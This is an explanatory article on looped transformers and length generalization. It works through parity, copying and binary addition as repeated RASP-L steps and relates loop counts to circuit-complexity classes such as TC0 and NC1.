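# Looped Transformers for Algorithmic Tasks: Parity, Copying, Addition and Beyond

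## What a looped transformer is and what problem it addresses

A looped transformer is a neural network that runs its input through the same group of layers many times. An ordinary transformer, the design behind today's large language models, sends its input once through a stack of layers, each with its own parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A looped transformer has a shorter stack and feeds the stack's output back in as its next input. It can therefore do more computation on a longer problem without adding parameters. Some papers call this design weight-tied or recurrent-depth. *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), uses "looped" and "recurrent-depth" interchangeably.

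Much of what researchers know about these models comes from small tasks with exact answers, such as adding two binary numbers. They usually train a model on short inputs and test it on longer ones.

### Tokens, layers and the hidden state

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In ordinary text a token is a word or part of a word, but in the tasks below it is a single symbol, such as 0, 1 or +. The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. It then repeatedly updates the vector at each position in the sequence. Together, these vectors make up the hidden state.

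Each layer updates the hidden state in two stages. *An Introduction to Transformers* (Turner, 2023) describes the first, attention, as giving each position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions. The layer computes the weights from the vectors themselves, so a position can draw heavily on one distant symbol and ignore its neighbours. In the second stage, a small network processes each position's vector separately, using the same parameters everywhere, so only attention moves information between positions.

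Both stages add their result to the existing vector instead of replacing it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the vector at each position as a running sum to which every layer contributes. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for each possible token, and the model can output the token with the highest score. In the decoder-only transformers that language models use, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions, so the answer has to come after the question.

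### The basic update

Write h_0 for the hidden state at the start, which holds the embeddings of the input. Write F for the block, the group of layers that the model repeats. The whole computation is then:

- h_0 = embeddings of the input
- h_{t+1} = F(h_t), for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1
- answer = the tokens read out from h_T

A loop is one application of F to the whole sequence, and T is the number of loops. If F has k distinct layers, the model runs k × T layers in total, which is its effective depth. Every loop uses the same parameters, so the parameter count depends on k but not on T.

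*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary transformer, which had 12 layers and 9.48 million parameters, with a looped one that had a single layer and a twelfth as many parameters.

| Model | Distinct layers (k) | Loops (T) | Effective depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12 | 1 | 12 | 9.48 million |
| Looped | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.79 million |
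| Looped | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.79 million |

Looping saves parameters but not computation, since twenty passes through one layer take about as much arithmetic as one pass through twenty layers of the same size. A looped model also isn't necessarily as capable as an unlooped model with the same effective depth. On the task of fitting a line to examples, Yang and colleagues found that their looped model with 12 loops performed worse than the 12-layer transformer, and they chose 20 loops for training. The looped layer has to do all the jobs that 12 separate layers could divide among themselves.

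Some designs add a few ordinary layers, which run only once, before and after the block, and many give the block the original input again in every loop. The update does not fix the number of loops T, so for long problems the model can be run with more loops than it used in training, although the extra loops are not guaranteed to help.

The equation does not require each loop to correspond to one step of an algorithm. The parameters stay the same from loop to loop, but the hidden state changes, and the block may respond differently to different states. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) trained a looped model to follow a chain of eight links through a graph in eight loops. On some inputs, the model's intermediate predictions moved forward mainly one node per loop, and on others mainly two.

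### Why a fixed number of layers is a problem

An ordinary transformer does more total computation on longer inputs because it processes every position, but the number of operations it can perform in sequence depends only on its number of layers. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) points out that if a function needs a separate sequential step for each input element, a transformer of any fixed depth will fail on inputs with more elements than layers. A looped transformer avoids this problem if its loop count increases with input length.

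The argument applies more to some tasks than to others, because a clever procedure may need fewer steps than the obvious one. Three tasks on binary strings have become standard tests.

| Task | Rule | Four-bit example |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Output 1 if the number of ones is odd, otherwise 0 | 1011 → 1 |
| Copy | Output the input string unchanged | 1011 → 1011 |
| Addition | Output the sum of two binary numbers | 1011 + 0110 → 10001 |

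In parity, flipping any single bit flips the answer, so a correct procedure must use every bit. The obvious method goes along the string and updates a running result once per bit. For 1011, the running result is 1, 1, 0 and finally 1.

When a transformer copies a string without repeated symbols, it can find its place by looking for the symbol it has just written. This doesn't work for binary strings, because all 0s are identical, as are all 1s. The model has to keep track of position instead, and the distance between each symbol and its copy grows with the length of the string.

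Addition (the third example is 11 + 6 = 17) is hard because of the carry. In binary, 0110 + 0001 is 00111, but 0111 + 0001 is 01000, so changing the lowest bit of one input changes four digits of the answer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du et al., 2024) has the model output the sum in the normal order, highest digit first, and always with one digit more than the inputs. The first digit of the output can therefore depend on a carry that started at the lowest digit. Other researchers make the task easier by reversing the output so that the lowest digit comes first.

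Tasks such as copying a string don't require a neural network, but they are useful for research because the correct procedure is known. A researcher can therefore say exactly what a model should have learned and compare its inner workings with that procedure. A few lines of code can generate as many correct examples as training requires. Researchers can also adjust the difficulty by changing the input length, which is why *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) uses problems of this general kind. Memorizing every input isn't feasible at larger sizes, because there are about a million binary strings of length 20 and about a trillion of length 40.

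### Length generalization and exact match

Length generalization means solving inputs longer than any in the training data. Ideally, a model trained only on inputs up to some finite length would solve the task at every length. No experiment can check every length, so experiments test a limited range. For example, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (Kuo, Chayti and colleagues, 2026) trains on inputs below 20 digits and tests on inputs of up to 60. Success over such a range is evidence that the model has learned a general procedure, though it could still fail on longer inputs.

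The usual score is exact match, which counts an output as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, produces a fully correct 40-token answer only about two times in three. Dehghani and colleagues trained a model on strings of 40 decimal digits, then tested it on copying strings of 400. It got 91% of the individual symbols right but only 35% of the whole strings. If the errors had been independent, almost none of the 400-digit strings would have been fully correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in some of the strings.

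The same exact-match score also means different things on different tasks, because the odds of guessing correctly differ. Parity has a one-bit answer, so random guessing is right about 50% of the time, and a model at 55% has learned almost nothing. On copying or addition at length 40, random guessing is almost never right.

### Looping compared with writing out the steps

Besides looping, a model can get more sequential steps out of a fixed stack of layers by using chain of thought, as language models commonly do. The model writes an intermediate result as text, reads it back as part of its input, and continues. The space for these results is often called a scratchpad. To find the parity of 1011, for example, a model could write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1 and take the last as its answer.

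*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) contrasts chain of thought, where each step adds one token to the end of the sequence, with looped transformers, where each loop recomputes the vectors at all positions without adding a token. A loop can therefore perform many operations in parallel. For example, computing the parity of eight bits takes seven pairwise combinations. A model that writes one result at a time needs seven steps, but a looped model could combine the bits in four pairs, then those results in two pairs, then the last pair, for a total of three rounds. The paper proves more generally that the number of written steps grows with the total number of operations, while the number of loops grows only with the longest chain of operations that depend on one another. However, the proof lets the model grow with the problem, so it does not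 guarantee that one trained block will learn the shorter computation for every input length.

Chain of thought also has advantages over looping. Xu and Sato show that sampling tokens at random lets chain of thought approximate some counting problems that a deterministic loop cannot handle efficiently. People can also read the written steps, whereas the intermediate states of a loop are vectors that take separate work to interpret.

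The main difference in training is the data. Teaching a model to write out its steps usually means collecting examples that include them. Fan and colleagues trained their looped models on only the inputs, the final answers, and the number of loops to run for each example. The loop count is less information than a full worked solution but more than ordinary training requires, and someone has to know enough about the task to supply it.

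### Origins

Recurrent neural networks, which are much older than transformers, reuse the same parameters at every step and traditionally read a sequence one symbol at a time. The Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues instead reuses its parameters over depth, updating all positions together at each step. It did better than the ordinary transformer on copying and addition but still got most strings wrong. On the 400-digit copying test, it got 35% of strings entirely right, compared with 3% for the ordinary transformer. On addition, it got 2% right, compared with 0%.

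In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues showed that running extra loops at test time can help a network solve larger problems than it was trained on. Their looped networks used convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions, instead of attention. One task was to compute the prefix sum modulo two, which is the parity of every initial stretch of a string, so 1011 becomes 1101. The networks trained on 32-bit strings. With ten loops, which made them 44 layers deep counting the layers outside the loop, they solved 31% of 40-bit strings, slightly more than the 25% solved by an ordinary 44-layer network. With more loops and no further training, they could exceed 90%, while ordinary networks as deep as 68 layers did far worse.

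Two papers from 2023 brought the idea back to transformers, one with weights set by hand and the other with trained models. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose the weights so that the input sequence held a program and its memory, and each loop executed one instruction. Nine layers were enough for a machine whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. Such a machine can in principle run any program, and the number of layers does not depend on the program's length. This shows what a looped transformer can express, but not whether training would find such weights, and Giannou and colleagues warn that their constructions do not resemble the way real language models are trained. Yang and colleagues (2023) trained looped transformers to fit functions to examples in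 the prompt. Their models did about as well as an ordinary transformer with twelve times the parameters, and better on some kinds of function.

Fan and colleagues then applied trained looped transformers to parity, copying and binary addition, using more loops for longer problems. After training on parity with up to 20 digits, their model was nearly perfect beyond 40. On copying and addition, it was almost perfect ten digits past the training range, where ordinary transformers that predict one token at a time had failed. Kuo and colleagues later trained the same architecture repeatedly on addition and found the results much less reliable than a single good run would suggest. Among runs that did equally well on the training lengths, some stayed accurate on far longer numbers, while others collapsed soon after 20 digits.

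## Writing parity, copying and addition as one repeated step

Extra loops help a looped transformer only if repeating some step helps solve the task. In long addition on paper, for example, every column follows the same rule, so a longer sum just repeats that rule more times. The step must also suit a transformer, which updates all positions at once and cannot reliably count along a string. Researchers identify suitable steps using RASP-L, a small programming language whose instructions match what transformer layers can do.

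### What RASP-L allows

Gail Weiss and colleagues designed the RASP language in 2021 to describe transformer computations as readable code. Some RASP programs need weights that a transformer could have but would be unlikely to learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to a subset that they expected transformers to learn, and called it RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable".

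A RASP-L program takes a sequence of any length and returns a sequence of the same length. Some operations act on each position separately, such as XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and AND, which gives 1 only if both are. The other main operation imitates an attention layer. Each position has a query, a key and a value. The operation compares each position's query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then takes the average, minimum or maximum of the values where the comparison succeeds.

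Shifting a sequence one place to the right takes a single attention operation. The key at position j is j + 1, the query at position i is i, and the operation tests whether they are equal. Position i therefore matches only position i − 1 and copies its symbol. The first position has no match and gets a 0, so 1011 becomes 0101.

A RASP-L program is a fixed list of lines with no loops or branches, and each line needs at most one transformer layer. It can imitate an "if" by computing both outcomes at every position and keeping one. Ordinary values are 8-bit integers, so each per-position function has few enough possible inputs for a network to memorize.

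Position numbers can grow without limit, but a program can only compare them or step to the next or previous one. It can't add two positions, halve one, or subtract the length of the input. Zhou and colleagues rule out such arithmetic because a model might learn position vectors that support it on inputs of length 20, but nothing would ensure that those vectors work at length 50.

These limits rule out the obvious solutions to all three standard tasks. For parity, a program can count the ones in a string, but it has to treat the count like a position number, so it can't test whether the count is even. Copying a binary string means looking back a distance equal to the string's length, which takes index arithmetic. Addition requires the program to find corresponding digits in two numbers and to send carries towards the front of the sequence, which a decoder-only transformer cannot do.

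### The conjecture and the 2023 results

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary decoder-only transformer is likely to length-generalize under three conditions. A single transformer must be able to produce the right next token at every input length, a RASP-L program must describe that computation, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The conjecture is based on the idea that a transformer tends to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data.

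*Looped Transformers for Algorithmic Tasks* tests the idea on small transformers that predict one token at a time. The table gives exact-match accuracy on inputs ten tokens longer than any in training.

| Task | Known RASP-L program? | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another | Yes | 100% |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 100% |
| Copying, all symbols different | Yes | 96% |
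| Sorting | Yes | 96% |
| Copying, repeated symbols | No | 0% |
| Addition | No | 0% |
| Parity | No | 0% |

In the 2024 conference version, Zhou and colleagues report that all 20 runs at every training length up to 45 scored about 0% on parity and addition. On parity, this is worse than random guessing. The score covers the whole output sequence, so the models probably failed to produce a well-formed one-bit answer.

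Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of tasks to make their programs shorter or longer. This is better evidence than a split between easy and hard tasks, which could have many explanations. For addition, they put matching labels on corresponding digits and reversed the answer. For parity, they added labels and a scratchpad for the running result. Models then scored 100% on both tasks at ten tokens beyond the training length. For finding the most frequent symbol, they had the model first write out the count of each symbol, as a person might. This made the RASP-L program more complicated, and the score fell from 100% to 0%. Variety in the training data also mattered, since models trained to count on sequences of a single length did not generalize at all.

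The conjecture is informal, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't predict how far beyond its training lengths a model will succeed, and finding the shortest program that fits a dataset is probably infeasible. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, add that nobody had proved a link between RASP-L and generalization or fully specified the language, and that without a full specification it was hard to prove that a task has no program. The "No" entries in the table mean only that nobody had found one.

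Huang and colleagues replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined relative based on counting. They proved that for tasks with a C-RASP program, an idealized learner that always prefers simpler transformers will eventually generalize to longer inputs. According to *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), parity provably has no program in the version of C-RASP with position information. Transformers can still represent some tasks outside C-RASP, but *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that the model or its weights would have to grow with the input, so a learner that favours simple solutions probably won't learn them.

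C-RASP has predicted experimental results well. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) tested transformers on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. The transformers generalized reliably on the languages inside C-RASP, but their accuracy on the others collapsed soon after the training length. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but notes that no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs need to be for the full C-RASP language.

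### Adding a loop: n-RASP-L

All of this concerns transformers with a fixed number of layers. Fan and colleagues asked which tasks become possible if a RASP-L program can run repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs. They call a program P an n-RASP-L program if it has the form

P = P_pre ∘ (P′)^T(n) ∘ P_post

The steps in the formula run from left to right. P_pre prepares the input once, P′ runs T(n) times, and P_post post-processes the output once. All three must be RASP-L programs, and T(n) is a whole number that depends on the problem length n. In a looped transformer, the block corresponds to P′ and the loop count is T(n).

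The extension is powerful because its definition doesn't require the program to compute T(n). RASP-L can't shift a string by n places, because that takes arithmetic on positions, but it can shift by one place. Repeating that step n times gives the full shift, and the loop count, which is set outside the program, supplies the information about length that the step can't compute.

In Fan and colleagues' layout, the input is the question, an end marker >, and enough # symbols to hold the answer. The model uses what they call full-output prediction, producing all the answer tokens together after the last loop. The answer begins in the > slot because that is where a decoder-only transformer predicts the token that follows the question. Outputs in earlier slots are ignored.

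The traces below follow the paper's published code. The example comments above the copying and addition code don't quite match what it does. For 001 + 111, the comment shows six ignored tokens before the answer and three # symbols after it, but the code produces seven ignored tokens and two # symbols.

### Parity of 1101

Preprocessing blanks out everything after the question and sets up a second sequence of zeros to hold the result. The repeated step has two parts:

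1. Shift the input one place to the right.
2. XOR the shifted input into the result sequence.

The answer slot is the fifth one, just after the gap in the table.

| Loop | Shifted input | Bit in the answer slot | Result in the answer slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `1101 0000` | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | `0110 1000` | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `0011 0100` | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | `0001 1010` | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | `0000 1101` | 1 | 1 |

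After four loops, every bit has passed through the answer slot once and the result is 1, which is correct because 1101 has three ones. In general, an input of n bits takes T(n) = n loops. Every position performs the same XOR, so the other slots of the result sequence fill with meaningless bits. The slots before the answer are ignored, and postprocessing replaces those after it with #.

The bits reach the answer slot in reverse order. This doesn't affect parity, because XOR gives the same result in any order, but a task that depends on input order would need a different step. Wu and colleagues use much the same layout in their parity experiments, with n loops for n bits and the answer in the separator's slot.

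Parity can also use a different repeated step. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language with loops and a compiler that turns its programs into transformer weights. One of its parity programs passes a running result from left to right while the bits stay in place. Each position has a flag that marks it as finished, and at the start only the first position is finished. In each loop, an unfinished position whose left neighbour has finished XORs the neighbour's result into its own bit and sets its own flag. After n − 1 loops, the last position holds the answer. For 1101, the positions end up holding 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1. The flags also show when the work is complete, whereas Fan and colleagues' program must be given the right number of loops.

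### Copying 1011

Copying needs only the shift. The program also keeps a second sequence, shifted at the same rate, that marks where the # symbols belong.

| Loop | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Start | `1011 >####` |
| 1 | `0101 1>###` |
| 2 | `0010 11>##` |
| 3 | `0001 011>#` |
| 4 | `0000 1011>` |

After n loops the string has moved n places and fills the answer slots. Postprocessing then replaces the leftover > with #, so the output is 1011 followed by an end marker.

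Repeated symbols cause no trouble because the program never searches for a symbol. Each symbol keeps its place relative to its neighbours. Copying also shows why the loop count matters, since running the same step three or five times would leave the string in the wrong place.

### Adding 001 and 111

Preprocessing lines up the two numbers, so that each digit of the first sits in the same slot as the matching digit of the second. One row then holds the partial sum and the other the carries. At the start they simply contain the two numbers. The repeated step is:

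1. Take the AND of the two rows. This becomes the new carry row.
2. Take the XOR of the two rows and shift it one place to the right. This becomes the new sum row.

The table begins at the first digit of the second number. The answer slots come after the gap.

| Loop | Sum row | Carry row | Values of the two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | `001 0000` | `111 0000` | 1 + 7 |
| 1 | `011 0000` | `001 0000` | 6 + 2 |
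| 2 | `001 0000` | `001 0000` | 4 + 4 |
| 3 | `000 0000` | `001 0000` | 0 + 8 |
| 4 | `000 1000` | `000 0000` | 8 + 0 |

The last column stays at 8 throughout because of an identity that holds for any two binary numbers:

a + b = (a XOR b) + 2 × (a AND b)

XOR adds each column without carrying, and AND gives a 1 in each column that produces a carry. Each carry belongs in the next column to the left, where it is worth twice as much.

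On paper, one would therefore move the carry left. A decoder-only transformer can't do this, because a position would have to read from a later one. The program instead moves the sum right and leaves the carry in place, which has the same effect because only the relative position of the two rows matters. The columns of both rows now lie one place further right. After one loop, for example, the units column is the slot just after the gap, so the carry row `001 0000` has the value 2.

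The same shift also moves the sum row right one place per loop, so after n + 1 loops it occupies exactly the n + 1 answer slots. The carry row must be empty by then. It never moves, while the units column moves one place per loop, so a 1 still in the carry row after t loops has a value of at least 2^t. After n + 1 loops that value would be at least 2^(n+1), which is more than two n-digit numbers can add up to. Some sums finish carrying much sooner, but this program still needs all n + 1 shifts to move the result into place.

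The looped program outputs the answer in the usual order, with the highest digit first. It doesn't need to reverse the digits, because none is final until the last loop, when all the carries have been resolved. Reversing helps a model that writes one token at a time, because the model can then work out each carry from the digits it has already processed. Zhou and colleagues found that with labelled digits, reversed addition generalized to sums with longer chains of carries than any in training. In the normal order, models failed on those sums until the training data included many long carry chains.

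The preprocessing fits RASP-L less clearly than the repeated step does. To line up the numbers, the code counts off the digits of each one and matches those in the same position. Zhou and colleagues' specification of RASP-L forbids comparing the results of two separate counts, so under a strict reading this program doesn't qualify. Their own program for finding the more common of two bits breaks the same rule, which suggests the rule may be stricter than they intended. Still, they called index operations, including finding matching digits, the most prohibitive part of addition, and Fan and colleagues' program does that part outside the loop.

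### Checking a new task

To see whether another task fits this form, one can ask:

- Is there a single step that, repeated, solves the task, with the same instructions at every input length?
- Does the step use only operations that RASP-L allows, such as shifts by a fixed distance and per-position functions of small values?
- Does information ever need to move left? If so, can something else move right instead?
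- Can one calculate the number of repetitions from the input length alone?
- Can a fixed amount of work prepare the input and tidy the output?

The parity program can be extended to count the ones in a binary string and write the total in binary, lowest digit first, a task Fan and colleagues include in their experiments as "binary sum". The program already computes the lowest digit of the total. To compute the rest, each answer slot also takes the AND of its old digit and the incoming bit, and passes that carry to the slot on its right in the next loop. For 1111, the lowest digit goes 1, 0, 1, 0 as the four bits arrive, producing carries in loops 2 and 4. The second carry takes two more loops to propagate to the third slot, which leaves 001, or four.

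The task meets the requirements because the step is the same at every length and carries move to the right. The last bit arrives in loop n, and its carry may still have to cross all the remaining digits of the answer, so this version needs about n + log₂ n loops rather than n.

Fan and colleagues note that their definition does not cover tasks that need several loops in sequence. If preprocessing could not line up the two numbers in an addition, for example, a program could line them up by shifting the first number right n + 1 times, and then run the carrying loop. Each loop repeats a simple step, but the two steps are different and the definition allows only one.

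The boundary isn't always sharp, because a single step can contain instructions for two jobs and use a stored flag to choose between them. Shaw and colleagues wrote a program of this general kind for SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program uses the same layer to parse the command and then write out the actions. The longest examples need up to 512 repetitions of that layer.

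### A program does not guarantee a trained model

A program shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In *ALTA*, Shaw and colleagues compared compiled and trained transformers on parity. The transformers they compiled from their programs always gave the right answer. They also trained several kinds of transformer, including ones with shared layers, on inputs of up to 20 bits paired with their answers, then tested them on inputs of 21 to 40 bits. The trained models could handle some longer strings but failed whenever a string had more ones than they had seen in training.

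This is how a model would behave if it had learned to count the ones in a single layer and memorized which totals are odd. In ALTA, that method takes 31 rules, while the step-by-step method takes seven. The model seems to have learned the method that needs the fewest layers rather than the one with the shortest description, which is some evidence against the idea that transformers learn the shortest program. However, that idea measures length in lines of RASP-L, which are not equivalent to ALTA rules.

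A network did learn the step-by-step method when Shaw and colleagues set its attention weights by hand and trained the rest of it to reproduce the program's intermediate values in every layer. With positions described relative to each other, the trained network generalized to all the lengths they tested. Later, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) designed a training objective that rewards simple solutions. The objective favoured a simple, hand-built solution to an algorithmic task over more complicated ones, but standard training methods failed to reach such a solution from random starting weights.

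Looped models can fail in the same way on tasks that consist of one repeated operation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) tested two looped designs on repeatedly applying a polynomial and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. One design generalized to longer problems for every composite divisor tested, but for only one prime, 11. The other failed for all the primes and some of the composites. The program has the same form for every divisor, so its existence can't explain why some of these models succeeded and others didn't.

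A model that succeeds may not have learned the program in the trace. Fan and colleagues trained their addition models with n loops, one fewer than their program needs. The trained models also respond differently to extra loops. In the hand-written programs, extra loops push a copied string or a sum out of its slots but don't change a parity answer, because only zeros arrive after the last bit. The trained models instead stayed correct for some extra loops on copying and addition, but not on parity.

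## How many loops a task needs in principle

The programs for parity, copying and addition take about one loop per symbol, but the tasks may need fewer. A procedure that takes log₂ n loops for n symbols would handle a million symbols in 20 loops. Complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the size of the input, gives bounds on how far the loop count can fall. Some of these bounds rest on unproved conjectures.

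Giannou and colleagues built a machine out of a looped transformer. It executes one instruction per loop, so a task that a program solves in t instructions needs at most t loops, provided the input sequence has room for the program and its memory. Far fewer loops are usually enough, because a loop can update every position at once, while the machine executes only one instruction at a time.

### Circuits as a measure of depth

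Theorists usually measure parallel computation with Boolean circuits. A circuit is an acyclic network of gates, each of which reads some bits and outputs one bit. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Gates at the same level can work simultaneously, so depth counts the steps that must run in sequence, much as the number of layers does in a transformer.

Each circuit accepts inputs of a single length, so solving a problem requires a family of circuits, one per length. In the classes below, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length n, for example as n² or n³.

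| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | Constant | Binary addition |
| TC0 | The same, plus threshold gates | Constant | Parity |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | Proportional to log n | Composing permutations of five objects |
| TC1 | As in TC0 | Proportional to log n | Finding whether a graph has a path between two points |

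A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, for a fixed number k, so it can compare the number of 1s with k in one step.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Parity is provably outside AC0, so AC0 and TC0 differ. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 also differ, but nobody has proved it, and Le and colleagues still treat it as a conjecture in their 2026 survey.

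Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, even if the precision of their numbers grows in proportion to log n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, start from this theorem, which they and others had proved earlier. The usual argument that a task needs more loops on longer inputs combines this theorem with the assumption that the task is outside TC0. If TC0 were proved equal to NC1, the argument would fail for tasks in NC1.

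### Parity needs few layers but is hard to learn

Parity was one of the first tasks to suggest a hard limit on transformers. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn studied a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each attention head reads only one position. Hahn proved that one can fix a small fraction of the input bits so that the model's output depends on few of the rest. Flipping a bit that doesn't affect the output still changes the parity, so the model must get some inputs wrong.

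Ordinary attention takes averages over many positions, which gets around this proof. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it computes parity at any length:

1. The first attention layer averages the bits. This gives k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the sequence length.
2. Each position compares its own number with k, and only position k marks itself.
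3. The second attention layer compares the even positions with the odd ones to find which group contains the mark.

For 1011, k is 3, so the mark falls on an odd position and the answer is 1. The hand-built transformer answered correctly on every test string, at lengths up to 1,000. But the mark is only 1/n in size, and averaging shrinks it further. By the paper's formula, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most about 0.50005 for a sequence of 100 tokens. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the vectors, can restore the confidence at every length, but only without the small constant that practical implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

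Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that one layer is not enough for parity, so two is the minimum. Their proof uses average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. This is n for parity on n bits, but for a one-layer transformer it can grow no faster than √n, up to logarithmic factors. They also gave a four-layer construction with ordinary attention and no layer normalization, whose position vectors, unlike Chiang and Cholak's, do not depend on the input length.

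Parity therefore needs no extra loops in principle, yet Chiang and Cholak found that training did not produce a transformer that computes it. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation. They proved that if a fixed-depth transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity, then on long enough inputs, tiny random changes to its parameters substantially change its outputs. The parameter settings that work are isolated points, which are hard to reach by adjusting parameters in small steps. A slightly different setting may work on short inputs but fails on sufficiently long ones.

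Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the parameters affected the output. In models that had learned parity, the effect grew steadily with input length. For less sensitive functions, such as deciding whether most bits are ones, it was orders of magnitude smaller and barely grew. The theory applies only to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. It also describes the solutions but not how training reaches them.

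Writing out the running parity removes the problem, because each written result depends only on the previous result and one new bit. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, models that did this remained robust to parameter changes even at lengths around 300. A loop that adds one bit at a time to a running result has equally simple steps. It uses more loops than parity needs, but each step may be easier to learn. The comparison is imperfect, because the written version receives the correct running result during training, whereas a looped model trained only on final answers doesn't.

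### Composing permutations of five objects

Parity can be seen as a shuffling problem with two cups, where a 1 swaps them and a 0 leaves them alone. The final arrangement depends only on the number of swaps, so counting is enough. In the harder version, the task is to find the final arrangement of five objects after a list of rearrangements. S5 is the set of all 120 rearrangements, or permutations, of five objects.

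Order matters in this version. Swapping the objects in the first and second places, and then those in the second and third, gives a different result from doing the swaps in the opposite order. Order also matters with three or four objects, but TC0 circuits can still solve those cases, so order alone doesn't make the problem hard. Five is the smallest number of objects for which composing permutations is as hard as any problem in NC1, which follows from a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s. A constant-depth threshold circuit for S5 would therefore place all of NC1 inside TC0. If the two classes differ, as most theorists expect, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose permutations in S5 at every length.

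### Combining symbols in pairs

However, the depth for S5 need not grow in proportion to n. A model can combine neighbouring permutations before knowing what came earlier, so it can process different parts of the list in parallel. The same method works for every regular language, because each symbol acts as a rule for changing the state of a machine with fixed memory, and two such rules in a row combine into another rule.

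Take a lamp with four buttons. *On* and *Off* set the lamp, *Flip* reverses it and *Keep* does nothing. The sequences that leave the lamp on form a regular language. Here are eight button presses, combined in pairs:

| Round | Presses covered by each rule | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | Flip, On, Flip, Keep, Flip, Flip, Keep, Flip |
| 1 | 2 | On, Flip, Keep, Flip |
| 2 | 4 | Off, Flip |
| 3 | 8 | On |

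In round 1, for instance, *Flip* followed by *On* has the same effect as *On* alone, and two flips cancel to give *Keep*. After three rounds, a single rule covers the whole sequence and leaves the lamp on, whatever its initial state. Every round halves the number of rules, so n presses take ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds (log₂ n rounded up).

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a looped transformer can carry out this procedure for any regular language, with the same parameters at every input length. At the start, every position is active and holds the rule for its own symbol. In each loop:

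1. Each active position retrieves the rule held by the previous active position.
2. It looks up the combination of the two rules in a table stored in the block's parameters.
3. It counts the active positions up to and including itself, and stays active only if the count is even.

With eight symbols, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 stay active after the first loop, positions 4 and 8 after the second, and position 8 after the third. Information moves only to the right, as a decoder-only transformer requires. If the length is not a power of two, a marker at the end of the sequence collects the leftover rules and combines them in the right order.

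The block has eight layers, and nine more run once at the end, so the effective depth is 8⌈log₂ n⌉ + 9, or 33 layers for eight symbols and 89 for a thousand. This is shallower than processing one symbol per loop only when the input is long.

Step 3 tests whether a count is even, which RASP-L doesn't allow. Merrill and Sabharwal had to show separately that a transformer can compute remainders, using seven layers. Their program takes far fewer loops than one that moves along the string a symbol at a time, but its step is harder to learn by the RASP-L standard.

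### Paths through a graph

Merrill and Sabharwal apply the same doubling idea to graph connectivity, where the task is to decide whether a path leads from one vertex (a point in the graph) to another. Write B_ℓ(i, j) for the statement that a path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from i to j. A path of up to twice that length exists if there is a midpoint k that splits it into two such paths:

B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) is true if, for some k, both B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are true.

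The block has two layers. One checks, for every triple (i, k, j), whether there are paths from i to k and from k to j, and the other checks whether any midpoint k works for each pair (i, j). After ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops, the model has covered paths long enough to connect any two of the n vertices. It also needs 17 layers before the loops, mostly to identify which vertices each position represents, and one layer after them to read the answer.

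Running the block a fixed number of times gives a transformer of fixed depth that works on graphs up to a certain size. Merrill and Sabharwal state the bound for d layers as

n ≤ 2^((d − 20)/2)

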